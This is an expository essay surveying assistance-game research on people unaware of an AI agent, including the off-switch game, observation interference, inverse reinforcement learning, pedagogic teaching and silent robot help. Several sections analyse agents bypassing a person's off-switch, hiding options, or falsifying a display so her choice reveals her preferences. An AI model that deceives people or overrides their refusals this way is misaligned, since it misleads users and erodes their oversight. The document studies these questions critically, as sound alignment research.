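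Better information can do only limited damage. The agent can always defer, so it never has to leave her worse off than she would be alone, and better information never lowers what she earns alone. The most she can lose is what the agent was adding when her view was blurred, which was 1/3 in this example.

The off-switch game gives the agent no way to change her screen, but one is easy to add. Suppose the agent can blur the screen after it has seen the column, and she infers nothing from the blur. In column A, the agent blurs the screen and asks, and she says ON in rows 1 and 2. In column B, it leaves the screen sharp and asks, and she says ON only in row 1. The action now goes ahead in exactly the three states where it is beneficial, for an average of 2/3, and no pair of policies could do better. She doesn't know that anyone has steered her, and an agent with other aims could steer her just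 as easily.

### Why more information never hurts the agent

Under Proposition 6.3(a), giving the agent more information never lowers the pair's payoff when the person is unaware of the agent. The person's policy does not vary with the agent's, so the agent faces a problem with a single decision-maker. In such a problem, a more informative observation never lowers the best achievable payoff, by a theorem that David Blackwell published in the early 1950s.

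In Blackwell's sense, one observation is more informative than another if adding noise to the first, without looking at the state, can produce the second. An agent with the better observation can therefore act as it would have with the poorer one, but it may gain nothing from the extra information. When the person sees all three rows, the pair earns 1/3 whether or not the agent sees the column. With the blurred screen, seeing the column raises the payoff from 1/6 to 1/2.

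The same argument does not cover her information, because she uses it to plan as if she had no partner. Information that improves her plan for acting alone can make that plan worse for the pair.

An aware person in an optimal pair does not have this difficulty. Garber and colleagues take from Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010) the result that better information for either party never lowers the payoff of the optimal pair. This result applies when the worse information comes from adding noise to each party's observation separately. Noise that combines the two observations can give a party useful information. For example, suppose each party sees one of two digits, and the action is worth taking only when the digits differ. A device that hides both digits but shows the person whether they match leaves her better informed about whether to act.

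### Why the agent may ask a better-informed person less often

It seems natural that an agent should consult people more as they become better informed. Example 4.10 of the same paper shows that it may consult them less. The person has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the agent holds code of type A or B. All six combinations are equally likely, and running the code pays as follows:

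| Her version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first, the person sees only the first digit of the version number. Versions 1.0 and 1.1 average −0.75, so an unaware person says OFF if the digit is 1 and ON if it is 2. Asking her is worth 1 with either type of code, more than the agent gets by acting, so the agent always defers and the pair earns 1.

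Then she learns to read the full version number. Version 1.0 averages −2 and version 1.1 averages +0.5, so she now says ON with version 1.1. (The paper's appendix misprints some of these averages, but the result stands.) For code B, the value of asking her rises from 1 to 2. For code A, it falls from 1 to 1/3, because she lets the code run on version 1.1, where it loses 2. Running code A without asking is worth 2/3, so the agent stops asking about it. The pair earns (2/3 + 2)/2 = 4/3, more than before, although the agent now consults her only half the time.

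With code A, bypassing her changes the outcome only if she has version 1.0, in which case she would have refused an action worth 1. With version 1.1 she would have said ON anyway, so in this example the agent does not override any sensible objection.

An aware person, who would know that a question meant code B, would still refuse with version 1.0 and agree with the others. Signalling therefore does not cause the change in the agent's behavior. Garber and colleagues made the person unaware to find out whether it did. Their Proposition 6.4(a) is the general result that better information for an unaware person can make the agent defer less.

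Proposition 6.4(b) concerns the opposite remedy, an agent that knows less. In the example behind it, an assistant can try to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code, at the risk of adding new ones. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and only she knows which. The code is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs, and the assistant sees which. In those three cases, its repairs are worth 2, 3 or 4 to a novice and −4, −1 or 2 to an expert. The average is 3 for a novice and −1 for an expert, so an unaware novice says ON and an unaware expert says OFF.

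An assistant that can count the bugs accurately asks the programmer first when there are few or some. When there are many, it goes ahead without asking, because an expert would refuse repairs worth 2. The pair's payoff is 11/6. If the assistant cannot tell some bugs from many, an expert's refusals in those two cases would avoid a loss of 1 as often as they would forgo a gain of 2. The assistant then goes ahead in both cases and asks only when there are few bugs, which lowers the payoff to 5/3. Here, a designer who limited what the assistant can see to make it rely more on the programmer would make it ask less often.

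An agent can have good reasons to bypass an unaware person, just as it can with an aware one, and her unawareness can itself be the reason. If the action in the three-row game loses 1.5 instead of 4 in row 3, column A, the best policy with an aware person is still to ask in column A and shut down in column B. An unaware person refuses in rows 2 and 3. In column A, her refusals would forgo a gain of 2 in row 2 and avoid a loss of only 1.5 in row 3, so the agent acts in that column without asking. If the row is 3, it does harm that she would have prevented.

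In the original version of that game, the agent always asks the unaware person. With the aware person, it shuts down half the time, and that pair earns more. How often an agent asks is therefore a poor guide to how well it works with the person.

### Hiding information from a person who takes it at face value

In the off-switch game, the designer decides what the person sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), the agent and the person still share a payoff, but the interaction may last many steps, and the actions of each can affect what the other observes. An action is *observation-interfering* if the agent had another action available that would have changed the world in the same way, produced the same immediate reward, and given the person a more informative observation.

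Emmons and colleagues separate two ways in which a person may be naive:

- She *observes naively* if her policy is a best response to some agent policy that never takes an observation-interfering action. If a thermometer reads 37 degrees, she assumes that it is 37 degrees and does not treat the number as a message from the agent.
- She *acts naively* if, whenever her choice cannot affect how the state of the world changes, she picks whatever pays most at that moment. She will not accept a worse option to let the agent know something.

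An unaware person would normally do both, since she doesn't think there is an agent to send or receive messages. But a person who knows about the agent can also observe naively, as long as she trusts it not to interfere with what she sees. She may still learn from being asked a question.

Interference can help even a person who observes naively. In one example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics processors. The agent can see which versions are compatible with her other software, but she can't. It can't write to her, but it can remove entries from the list, so its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions. Any version she then picks will work, even if she doesn't know that anyone has edited the list.

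Each removal counts as interference, because the full list contains more entries. But the short list is more useful to someone who knows the policy, because it shows which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues therefore add a definition that judges the agent's policy as a whole, and prove that there is always an optimal pair in which the agent does not interfere in this broader sense. They also prove that some optimal pair involves no interfering actions at all if the agent has no private information or can send the person unlimited messages.

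The agent could then leave the list alone and write "version 12 works". This helps an aware user, but a person who is unaware in Garber and colleagues' sense ignores every message from the agent. Editing the list may be the only way to help her.

### Hiding information to learn what she wants

An agent may also interfere because it lacks information the person has. Suppose a user wants to run a job on a computing cluster and must choose between two machines. Each machine mainly uses either ordinary processors (CPUs) or graphics processors (GPUs), and its CPUs come from either AMD or Intel. She cares a lot about the kind of machine and a little about the brand, but the agent knows neither preference. The agent will later have to choose between a CPU machine and a GPU machine for her.

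If both machines on offer are CPU machines, a user who acts naively picks her favourite brand, so the agent learns nothing about which kind of machine she prefers. If the agent alters the display so that one of them appears to be a GPU machine, her choice reveals whether she prefers CPU or GPU machines, which is the preference that matters.

An invented example shows why the false display can leave her better off. Suppose the right kind of machine is worth 10 to her and the right brand 1, with one AMD and one Intel machine on offer. Both are really CPU machines, so the kind makes no difference to the first job. With an honest display, she gains 1 from the brand now, and the agent later has an even chance of picking the right kind, which is worth 5 on average, for a total of 6. With the false display, she gets her favourite brand only half the time, which is worth 0.5 on average, but the agent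 later picks the right kind, which is worth 10, for a total of 10.5.

The user could also communicate her preference to the agent without any interference. They could agree that when the machines are of the same kind, choosing number 1 means "I prefer GPUs" and choosing number 2 means "I prefer CPUs". Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, because she would have to ignore which machine she likes better. They prove that in some games every optimal pair requires either that the person not act naively or that the agent interfere, even by the broader definition.

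Messages from the agent to the person do not help here, because the agent is the one that lacks the information. If both can send messages, however, there is always an optimal pair in which the person is naive in both senses and the agent never interferes. She can tell the agent her preference without giving anything up, instead of choosing a worse machine to express it.

But a person who acts as if there were no agent has no reason to write to it. The channel removes the incentive only if she uses it, and for that she has to know that something will read what she writes. Writing messages also takes her time. An agent with a single decision to make can ask her, but Emmons and colleagues have in mind assistants that make many decisions and would become a nuisance if they asked about each.

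### An experiment with five products

An agent can also have a reason to hide information because people make mistakes. Emmons and colleagues use a model in which the person chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × its value), so a larger β means fewer errors. In one example, a short summary shows which of two settings is better, and a long manual also shows by how much. The better setting is worth 1 or 7 with equal odds, and the worse one is worth 0. At β = 1, a reader of the summary compares an average of 4 with 0 and gets an average of about 3.93. A reader of the manual compares 1 with 0 half the time, and in those cases chooses the worse setting more than a quarter of the time, so the overall average falls to about 3.86.

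The experiment combines such errors with private information. The person chooses one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. She sees the first number for every product, and the agent sees the second number for some of them. The agent cannot tell her what it sees, but it hides a fixed number of products, from zero to four. Its best choice is to hide the products with the lowest second numbers, counting those it cannot see as 0.5. She then chooses among the remaining products by their first numbers, with errors that depend on β, and draws no conclusion from which products are missing.

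Emmons and colleagues simulated 30,000 rounds for each setting. When the agent saw two of its numbers and the person chose almost at random, it did best to hide four products, which amounts to choosing for her. When she chose more carefully, it did better to hide fewer, because hiding a product also removes something she knew. In a second set of runs, they varied how many numbers the agent could see. Each additional hidden product lowered the payoff when the agent saw none, and the gain from hiding grew as it saw more.

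The game is simple enough that one can calculate the average payoffs exactly for the two extremes of β. With two numbers visible to the agent, they are:

| Products hidden | She chooses at random | She always picks her highest visible number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

For the careful person, hiding one product is best, but it gains only about 0.02. If the agent could see all five of its numbers, it would do best to hide two or three, and she would earn about 1.42. Hiding too many products can lose far more than hiding the right number gains, at least with a person who chooses well.

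This experiment models the person with a formula, so it shows what an agent should do if people behaved that way, but not whether they do. It also leaves out the motive from the cluster example, because the agent never needs to learn the person's preferences. Emmons and colleagues leave the case where the agent does need to learn them, and tests with human subjects, to future work.

### How far the results carry

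Most of these propositions state that a game with some surprising property exists, which a single small example is enough to prove. They don't show how often such games occur. Garber and colleagues ask whether their examples are "natural", meaning whether they arise frequently in the real world, but don't answer the question.

The examples also assume that the agent knows the odds, the payoffs and her rule, and finds the exact best response. A trained system may not do any of this reliably. It could miss a profitable trick that the theory predicts, or hide something useful because it has misjudged how she will react. A plan based on the clinicians' usual answers would have gone wrong when they treated less after the software deferred. An agent will also often be unsure whether a person is aware of it.

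Because the off-switch game lasts one round, the person cannot learn from what happens to her. In practice, a user whose GPU machine keeps turning out to be a CPU machine will stop believing the display. The trick would then stop working, and the agent would also lose the benefit of her trust in everything else it shows her. The example includes neither of these losses.

What matters most in all these games is the shared payoff, by which the designer scores both the agent and the person. The agent bypasses her or edits her view because doing so raises that payoff. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff may not capture everything she cares about. If it leaves something out, her refusals may be the only sign of this, and an agent that treats them as mistakes will override them.

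Emmons and colleagues say "interference" rather than "deception" because a person who knows the agent's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. An unaware person does not know the policy, so in the cluster example she would believe that a CPU machine is a GPU machine. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could be open about when they interfere and let users override the interference. But if the agent disclosed the altered display before she chose, she would go back to choosing by brand, and the agent would learn nothing about the kind of machine she wants.

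## What is lost when the person cannot teach or signal

In the cluster example, the agent altered a display because the user picked her machine without thinking about what the agent could learn from her choice. Many systems that learn people's preferences by watching them assume that everyone behaves this way. They infer what a person wants by treating her behavior as the best way to get it. But a person who knows that a system is learning from her can often make her preferences much easier to learn while giving up little.

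### Inferring preferences from behavior

The usual method is *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which looks for a reward function that explains observed behavior. A reward function assigns points to situations. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with one and looks for behavior that earns as many points as possible. Usually many reward functions explain the same behavior, so some versions of IRL give each candidate a probability and update it as in the hidden-goal model, with reward functions in place of goals.

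The assumption that the person is unaware of the robot enters when the program calculates how likely her behavior would be under each candidate reward function. The program works out the best thing for her to do if there were no robot, usually with some allowance for mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as acting optimally "in isolation". A robot that uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and then acts on its estimate is making the best response to a person who doesn't know it is there.

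Assuming that people don't know an agent is there is reasonable for a car that learns from recordings of ordinary drivers, who had no reason to teach it anything. The assumption fits less well for a robot that learns by watching someone make coffee in a kitchen. If she works efficiently, she has no reason to open the cupboard where she keeps the spare coffee, so the robot never finds out where it is. If she were teaching, she would open the cupboard and perhaps also show what to do when the pot has stood on the hot plate for too long, even though this would slow down her own coffee. A robot that assumes she is only making coffee might then infer that she wanted something from the cupboard.

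### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to prove that the person's best strategy in CIRL, their assistance game in which only the person knows the payoff, is not always to act as if alone. A woman needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

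If the person ignores the robot, she makes two of whichever item she prefers, and one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. So if she makes two staples, the robot can infer that θ is below 0.5. It does best to act on the average of the values of θ that are still possible, which is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples:

| What she makes | Worth of her items | What the robot makes | Worth of its items | Total |
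|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

She loses 0.02 on her own work by making one of each, but gains 4.1 on the robot's. She comes out ahead whenever 92 times the value of her preferred item is less than 51, which means any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. The robot has no reason to change its policy in response, because the values in this range also average 0.5.

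The closer θ is to 0.5, the more she loses by ignoring the robot, up to almost 5 points out of 51. But she loses points under only about 11 percent of the possible preferences. Averaged over all possible preferences, the pair earns 69 if she ignores the robot and about 69.27 if she signals, a difference of 0.4 percent.

The average loss is small because the robot can infer most of what it needs to know from her ordinary work. If the robot saw nothing, it would make 50 of each and the pair would average 51.5. If it knew θ, they would average 69.28, hardly more than they earn when she signals.

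In both cases, the robot makes 90 of one kind if she makes two of that kind, and 50 of each if she makes one of each. The pair's loss comes entirely from her ignoring the robot, and the designer can't recover it by changing the robot's policy. Telling her that the robot is learning might help.

### A simulated person who teaches

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a larger game, in which a robot moves around a map. The reward at each place depends on its distance from 3 or 10 known points, with weights that only the person knows. During the first half of the game, a simulated person steers while the robot watches. The robot then starts from a random place and moves on its own, using an IRL method that treats better paths as more likely but allows for errors.

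One simulated person acts as if alone. In the example they show, she goes straight to the best place and stays there, so the robot learns where that is and little else. The other chooses the path that maximizes

(reward along the path) − η × (squared difference between what the path shows and what the robot expects from someone with her preferences)

The number η determines how much reward the person will give up to teach the robot. On the same map, she visits both areas of high reward, and the robot learns about both.

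The comparison used 500 random sets of weights for each number of points. The main measure was *regret*, the reward the robot misses because it doesn't know the true weights. The robot did better on this and on two other measures of learning when the person was teaching, and the differences were highly significant.

A follow-up varied how close to perfect the robot expects her behavior to be. Regret was lowest in the middle of the range, because a robot that allows for some mistakes is easier to teach. A robot that expects random behavior learns nothing from it, while one that expects perfection predicts the same path for many different preferences, so she can't show it which are hers.

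Programs played both people in these tests, and the one that taught knew how the robot learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected experienced users to start teaching too, but their experiment cannot show whether real people would.

### What people do when they are asked to teach

In *Showing versus Doing*, a paper first presented in 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) tested this with people recruited online. In their second experiment, 58 participants crossed a grid of colored tiles to a goal worth 10 points. Each tile color (orange, purple or cyan) could either be safe or lose the participant 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions, and participants knew which one applied. Half of them only collected points. The other half also knew that another person would watch their path and use what it revealed on a different grid, and that they would receive that person's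 points as a bonus.

The first group took efficient routes, while the second went out of their way to cross several safe colors and sometimes walked back and forth between them. The second group returned to tiles an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 in the first group. These loops earn no points, but they show a learner which colors are safe. Both groups won about the same number of points, so teaching barely lowered their scores in this game.

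A standard IRL program also recovered the true reward function more accurately from the second group's paths, although it was built on the assumption that people just do the task. Teaching can therefore help a robot that isn't designed to recognize it. But these participants had explicit instructions to teach and believed their pupil was a person, so the experiment doesn't show how often someone would teach a robot without being asked.

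### When the robot is wrong about whether she is teaching

If a person is teaching a robot, a designer could try to help the robot learn more by having it expect to be taught. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens if that expectation is wrong. In the paper, a *literal* person simply pursues her goal, while a *pedagogic* person chooses her behavior to inform a robot that assumes she is literal. A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that she is pedagogic.

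In one example, a robot watches a person to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If it is not, both take the pavement. Suppose walking on the grass is allowed half the time. When the person takes the pavement, a literal robot still gives a one in three chance that the grass is allowed, but a pedagogic robot is certain that it is not.

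To put payoffs on this, suppose the robot can later take a shortcut across the grass, worth 3 if that is allowed and −1 if it is not, or go around for 0. The literal robot always takes the shortcut, since even a one in three chance of gaining 3 is worth the risk. The pedagogic robot takes it only if it has seen her on the grass. The average payoffs are:

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
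| Literal person | 1 | 0.75 |
| Pedagogic person | 1 | 1.5 |

With a literal person, the best payoff a robot can achieve here is 1, compared with 1.5 for the optimal pair. Her failure to teach therefore reduces the pair's payoff by a third on average. This loss is far larger than with the paperclips, because a person who doesn't mind which way she walks reveals little by her choice.

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs come in the same order in every game with a shared payoff, although some may tie:

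1. A pedagogic person does at least as well with a pedagogic robot as with a literal one, because the pedagogic robot's policy is the best response to hers.
2. A literal robot does at least as well with a pedagogic person as with a literal one, because her teaching is meant to improve on ignoring that robot.
3. A literal person does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pedagogic one, because the literal robot's policy is the best response to hers.

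A robot that takes a pedagogic person literally never does worse than one that expects a literal person to teach. The first mistake does limited damage because the pedagogic person designed her lesson for a robot that takes her literally. A robot that wrongly expects a lesson also draws conclusions from what the person did not do. For example, it draws a conclusion from her not walking on the grass, when she may have had no reason to walk there.

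The choice of which robot to build also depends on how many people teach, so the proof alone doesn't settle it. In the grass example, the pedagogic robot gets more reward on average if over a third of people are pedagogic. The literal robot is safer in the sense that its reward depends less on estimating this share correctly.

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the paths from Ho and colleagues' colored grid. Each robot guessed which of the eight reward functions a participant had been given. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot was significantly less accurate with people who were only collecting points than the literal robot was with people who were teaching. The theory also predicts that the pedagogic robot will do clearly better than the literal robot with people who are teaching, and it did when Milli and Dragan simulated people who followed the teaching model exactly.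 With the real participants, the literal robot did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Part of the explanation is that some people who try to teach don't do it the way the pedagogic model predicts. The literal model fit 89.7 percent of the people who were only collecting points better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 percent of those who were teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70 percent followed the pedagogic model and the rest followed the literal one, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

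A drop of that size still would not have put the pedagogic robot behind, so the real teachers must also have differed from the model in ways Milli and Dragan did not identify. They suggest making robots easier to teach instead of adding more assumptions about how people teach. I find that convincing for a robot that will meet many strangers, though the evidence comes from one small game.

### Why a better prediction can lead to a worse inference

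As a remedy, Milli and Dragan tried a more accurate model of how people teach, one that mixes literal and pedagogic behavior. It predicted the teachers' paths much better than either pure model, but it did not make the pedagogic robot any better at guessing the reward function.

They show with a small example how this can happen. A person wants either A or B, which the robot assumes are equally likely, and she can do one of three things. The robot has a record of nine past cases:

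| What she did | She wanted A | She wanted B |
|---|---|---|
| First action | 2 | 0 |
| Second action | 1 | 2 |
| Third action | 0 | 4 |

Only the second action leaves any doubt about what she wanted. One model, which matches the record exactly, predicts that people take this action a third of the time whether they want A or B, so a robot using it considers A and B equally likely after seeing the action. Another model wrongly puts the rate at two thirds for people who want B, so a robot using that model gives B a probability of two thirds.

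The accurate model makes the recorded actions four times as probable as the inaccurate model does. But for the three doubtful cases, the inaccurate model assigns a higher combined probability to what people wanted, 4/27 compared with 1/8. (The printed proof multiplies the first figure by a further 2/3, which would reverse the result.) The inaccurate model does better here because its error offsets the robot's mistaken assumption that A and B are equally common, when B is twice as common as A in the record.

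A designer who wants to know what people want should therefore test a model on cases where people's preferences are known, rather than rely only on how well it predicts what they do next.

### Lessons the designer did not ask for

People who know that a machine is learning from them may also try to teach it something other than their own preferences. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. According to WashU Arts & Sciences, part of the researchers' university, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants and the payouts were between 1 and 6 dollars.

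Some participants knew that their answers would train an AI to make proposals. They rejected unfair splits more often than the others, even when they could not benefit from the AI's training themselves. An IRL program that assumed they were acting as if alone would conclude that they care more about fairness, compared with money, than their usual behavior shows. Whether that is a mistake depends on the program's purpose. If it is meant to propose the splits that people think an AI should propose, it may be right to learn from these refusals.

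People who had trained an AI also kept to their new behavior when they played again, knowing that no AI would learn from their answers. Announcing that the training is over may therefore not be enough for a designer to find out how people act when nothing is learning from them.

These participants may not have been pedagogic in Milli and Dragan's sense. In three further experiments, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, told some participants that their answers would train an AI to respond to proposals in a later session. Participants tended to refuse unfair offers, even though accepting them would have earned them more both immediately and later. Treiman and colleagues infer that people training an AI rely on intuition rather than working out how their answers will affect its behavior.

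Film and music services often assume that a user's choices reveal the same tastes under any recommendation algorithm. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) points out that users may choose with future recommendations in mind. Someone might skip a horror film she would enjoy because she does not want ten more on her home page. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) proves in a theoretical model that data from such users do not reliably show how they would behave under a different algorithm. A richer set of user models can lower the platform's payoff, just as it can make things worse with the pedagogic robot. The platform in this model profits from engagement, so users may have reasons to mislead it that a person in an assistance game would not have.

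Some people also teach machines that are not learning. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some of these, the robot followed a script, but its gaze and apparent responsiveness made people think it was learning, and they exaggerated their movements and adjusted their timing to help it. Recordings made near such a robot would not show how people work alone.

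People also have very different ideas of how to help. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at three stages of learning and asked how they would help. The 204 answers included praise and criticism, corrections, demonstrations, facts about the task, and deliberately leaving the robot alone. The answers were hypothetical, but they suggest that a robot that expects only informative demonstrations will misread much of what people do to teach it. For example, it might conclude that someone who stands back to let it practice has nothing to teach.

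### When the person is wrong about what the agent can do

So far, the robot has had a wrong model of the person. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) studies the reverse case. The agent and the person share a payoff and both see the state of the world. The agent has a correct model of what their actions will lead to, but the person's model may be wrong. The agent commits to a policy, and the person chooses the best response to it according to her own model.

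Suppose a car drives itself and its passenger can take over, at a cost of 1 for the effort. She overestimates the risk of an accident in the faster lanes:

| Lane | Real value | Value in her model |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5 | 0 |
| Middle | 4 | 1.5 |
| Slow | 2 | 2 |

An agent that assumes she has the right model takes the fast lane. She then moves the car to the slow lane, which takes an effort of 1, so the pair earns 2 − 1 = 1. An agent that adopts her model takes the slow lane, and the pair earns 2. An agent that knows about her mistake takes the middle lane. She thinks moving to the slow lane from there would gain only 0.5, less than the effort, so she leaves the car alone and the pair earns 4.

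Dimitrakakis and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a motorway and of a game about finding food and maintaining a shelter. The agent that knew the person's model did considerably better than the one that assumed she was right. When taking over carried little penalty, assuming she was right was even worse than adopting her mistakes.

They also prove a limit on what the agent can lose by assuming that she is right. If ū is the payoff of the optimal pair and each step pays between 0 and 1, the agent's half of that plan earns at least

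ū − 2γd / (1 − γ)²

Here γ discounts later steps, and d is the sum of the differences between the two models' probabilities of what happens next, for the state and pair of actions where that sum is largest.

This guarantee is weak in long interactions. With γ = 0.95, the value used in the simulations, no plan can earn more than 20, but the bound on the loss is 760 × d. The bound reaches 20 when d is about 0.026, which means moving 1.3 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. A person who is unaware of an agent that can do anything useful will normally be wrong by more than that, and the bound then puts no useful limit on the loss.

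The unaware person fits the framework, although Dimitrakakis and colleagues do not discuss her. They define the agent's *perceived influence* as the largest difference that its choice of action could make to what happens next, according to her model. The definition allows this to be zero in every state. She then expects the same results whatever the agent does, so her policy does not depend on the one it commits to. This is the policy she would follow alone only if her model is also right about what her own actions would do without the agent.

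Finding the agent's best policy is NP-hard in general. It is easier when the person's policy is fixed, as in the off-switch game, but the agent can then no longer influence her through its commitments, as it did by choosing the middle lane. A passenger who did not know that the car could drive itself would keep hold of the wheel and steer into the slow lane, and the pair would earn 1 whatever the agent had planned.

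## Helping people who do not expect help

A robot that carries supplies around a hospital shares the corridors with nurses who have not asked for its help and do not expect it. If the robot helps one of them, she finds out only when she comes across the result. Until then, a designer is right to model her as unaware.

*Planning for Serendipity*, a 2015 conference paper by Chakraborti, Briggs and colleagues, shows how a robot can plan such favours. In the paper's scenario, a search-and-rescue commander has to examine casualties in one room of a building and needs a medical kit. The robot has its own tasks in the same building, and at first the two cannot communicate. Chakraborti (2016), in *Planning for Symbiotic Action*, calls such a robot a colleague rather than a teammate, because it shares no goal with her and has not committed to helping. The robot knows where everything is and what she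 is trying to do, and it predicts that she will follow the most efficient plan she could carry out alone.

### A kit in a nearer room

Suppose eight rooms lie in a row, each opening into the next. A nurse in room 1 has to treat a patient in room 3, and she knows that the kit is in room 8. Walking to the next room, picking up the kit, putting it down and treating the patient each count as one action. She walks to room 8 (7), picks up the kit (1), walks back to room 3 (5) and treats the patient (1), for a total of 14 actions.

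A robot in room 8 could carry the kit towards her in a closed drawer. It starts at the same time as she does.

| Robot takes the kit to | Robot has put it down after | She first enters the room after | Her cost if it is there in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 6 | 4 steps | 5 steps | 10 |
| Room 5 | 5 steps | 4 steps | 8 |
| Room 3 | 7 steps | 2 steps | 4 |

Only room 6 works. If the robot heads for room 5, she passes it one step before it unpacks the kit, and walks on to an empty shelf in room 8. The other two rooms would be better for her if she waited, but she has no reason to.

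The robot takes four actions to save her four, so the total is still 14. Helping is worthwhile only if her time is more valuable than the robot's.

### How the planner keeps her original plan intact

Chakraborti and colleagues look for a *composite plan*, a list of actions for both the robot and the person that reaches her goal with less effort from her. The robot's help replaces one stretch of her original plan. Outside that stretch, she may skip planned actions but never has to add new ones. In a variant, she works out the best new plan for herself once the help has appeared.

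Two further conditions follow from her not expecting anything:

1. Up to her first new action, she does exactly what she had planned. In the example, she walks from room 1 to room 6 as she would have done anyway.
2. After the interruption, she must be able to finish without more help, because the robot has not promised any.

The planner turns all this into an *integer program*, a set of linear conditions on whole-number variables that standard software can solve. For each action a and step t, the variable x(a, t) is 1 if the action happens at that step and 0 if it does not. Similar variables record which facts are true after each step. Ordinary conditions ensure that nobody picks up a kit that isn't there or does two things at once. Two more variables, ξ₁ and ξ₂, mark the first and last steps of the interruption. With T steps in total, the new conditions are:

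- x(a, t) ≥ (ξ₁ − t)/T, for the action she had planned for step t
- x(a, t) ≤ 1 + (ξ₂ − t)/T, for every action of the robot

In the nurse's case, T is 14 and the interruption begins at step 6, when she picks up the kit. At step 5, the first condition requires x to be at least 1/14. x can only be 0 or 1, so it has to be 1, and she makes her planned move. From step 6 on, the right-hand side is zero or less, so the condition no longer restricts her. The second condition sets an upper limit, which is below 1 after ξ₂, so the robot has to stop acting.

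Among the plans that meet these conditions, the program picks the one with the lowest value of

(total cost of all actions) + K × (ξ₂ − ξ₁)

K is a large constant that penalizes long interruptions. (One printed condition, ξ₂ ≤ ξ₁ + 1, would make every interruption equally short, so the inequality sign is presumably the wrong way round.) Chakraborti and colleagues include the penalty because a person may struggle to find a very different plan halfway through, and may see a long change as interference. The robot will therefore sometimes do less than it could, which is useful if the person has commitments that it doesn't know about.

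In the paper's main example, the commander's own plan takes 13 actions, including a detour into a room to fetch a kit. The robot collects a second kit and hands it to her in a hallway on her route, and she finishes in 11. This takes the robot four actions, so the pair's total rises from 13 to 15. If the robot's actions count half as much as hers, the weighted total is still 13, and it is lower if they count less.

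### How often silent help is possible

Chakraborti and colleagues ran the planner on 200 versions of the problem, with random positions for the kits, the commander and the robot. The commander's own plan cost 9.825 on average. The researchers also tested letting the robot tell her in advance what it would do. The table shows how many problems the robot could help with and the average cost to the pair over all 200. The discount is how much less a robot action costs than one of the commander's.

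| Discount | Silent: problems | Silent: cost | Announced: problems | Announced: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 9.82 | 13 | 9.72 |
| 50% | 12 | 9.76 | 40 | 9.25 |
| 90% | 32 | 9.55 | 70 | 8.51 |

Even when the robot's work added almost nothing to the cost, silent help was possible in only 32 problems and lowered the average cost by less than 3 percent. With announcements, the saving was about 13 percent. Announcements had no cost in these runs, so this is the most that announcing help could save. Without them, almost four fifths of that saving was lost because the robot had to leave her plan undisturbed until the help arrived.

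Planning took 29 seconds for silent help, 34 seconds with announcements and 45 seconds for the best joint plan. Treating her as unaware saved only about a third of the computing time, far less than in the off-switch game. The joint problem is much easier here because neither party has private information to interpret and the result of every action is certain, so a joint plan is just a longer list of actions.

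These figures also depend on the assumption that the robot is right about her goal and plan. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest adding a program that guesses her plan from what she has done so far, but they did not test one.

### When the help goes wrong

She may commit to the longer route before the help is ready. In a second example from the paper, her kit is in a room near the start of her route, and she turns off to fetch it before the robot can meet her in the hallway. Her own plan again costs 13 and the handover plan 11, but the planner has to reject the handover. If the robot can tell her that it will be in the hallway with a kit, the planner chooses the handover again.

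A robot that can't talk might try to get the same result by locking the room with her kit in it, so that she has to walk on. Chakraborti and colleagues give this as an example of what their conditions are meant to prevent, because she might well look for the key.

The nurse may also fail to notice the help. She could walk straight through room 6 without seeing the kit, since she isn't looking for it there, and then find the shelf in room 8 empty. If she spots the kit on her way back, she finishes after 14 actions, the same as if the robot had done nothing. If she searches room 8 first or sets off for another ward, the robot has made things worse, and she will probably think that somebody took the kit. The commander in the main example doesn't run this risk, because the robot leaves her original kit where it was and hands her the other one.

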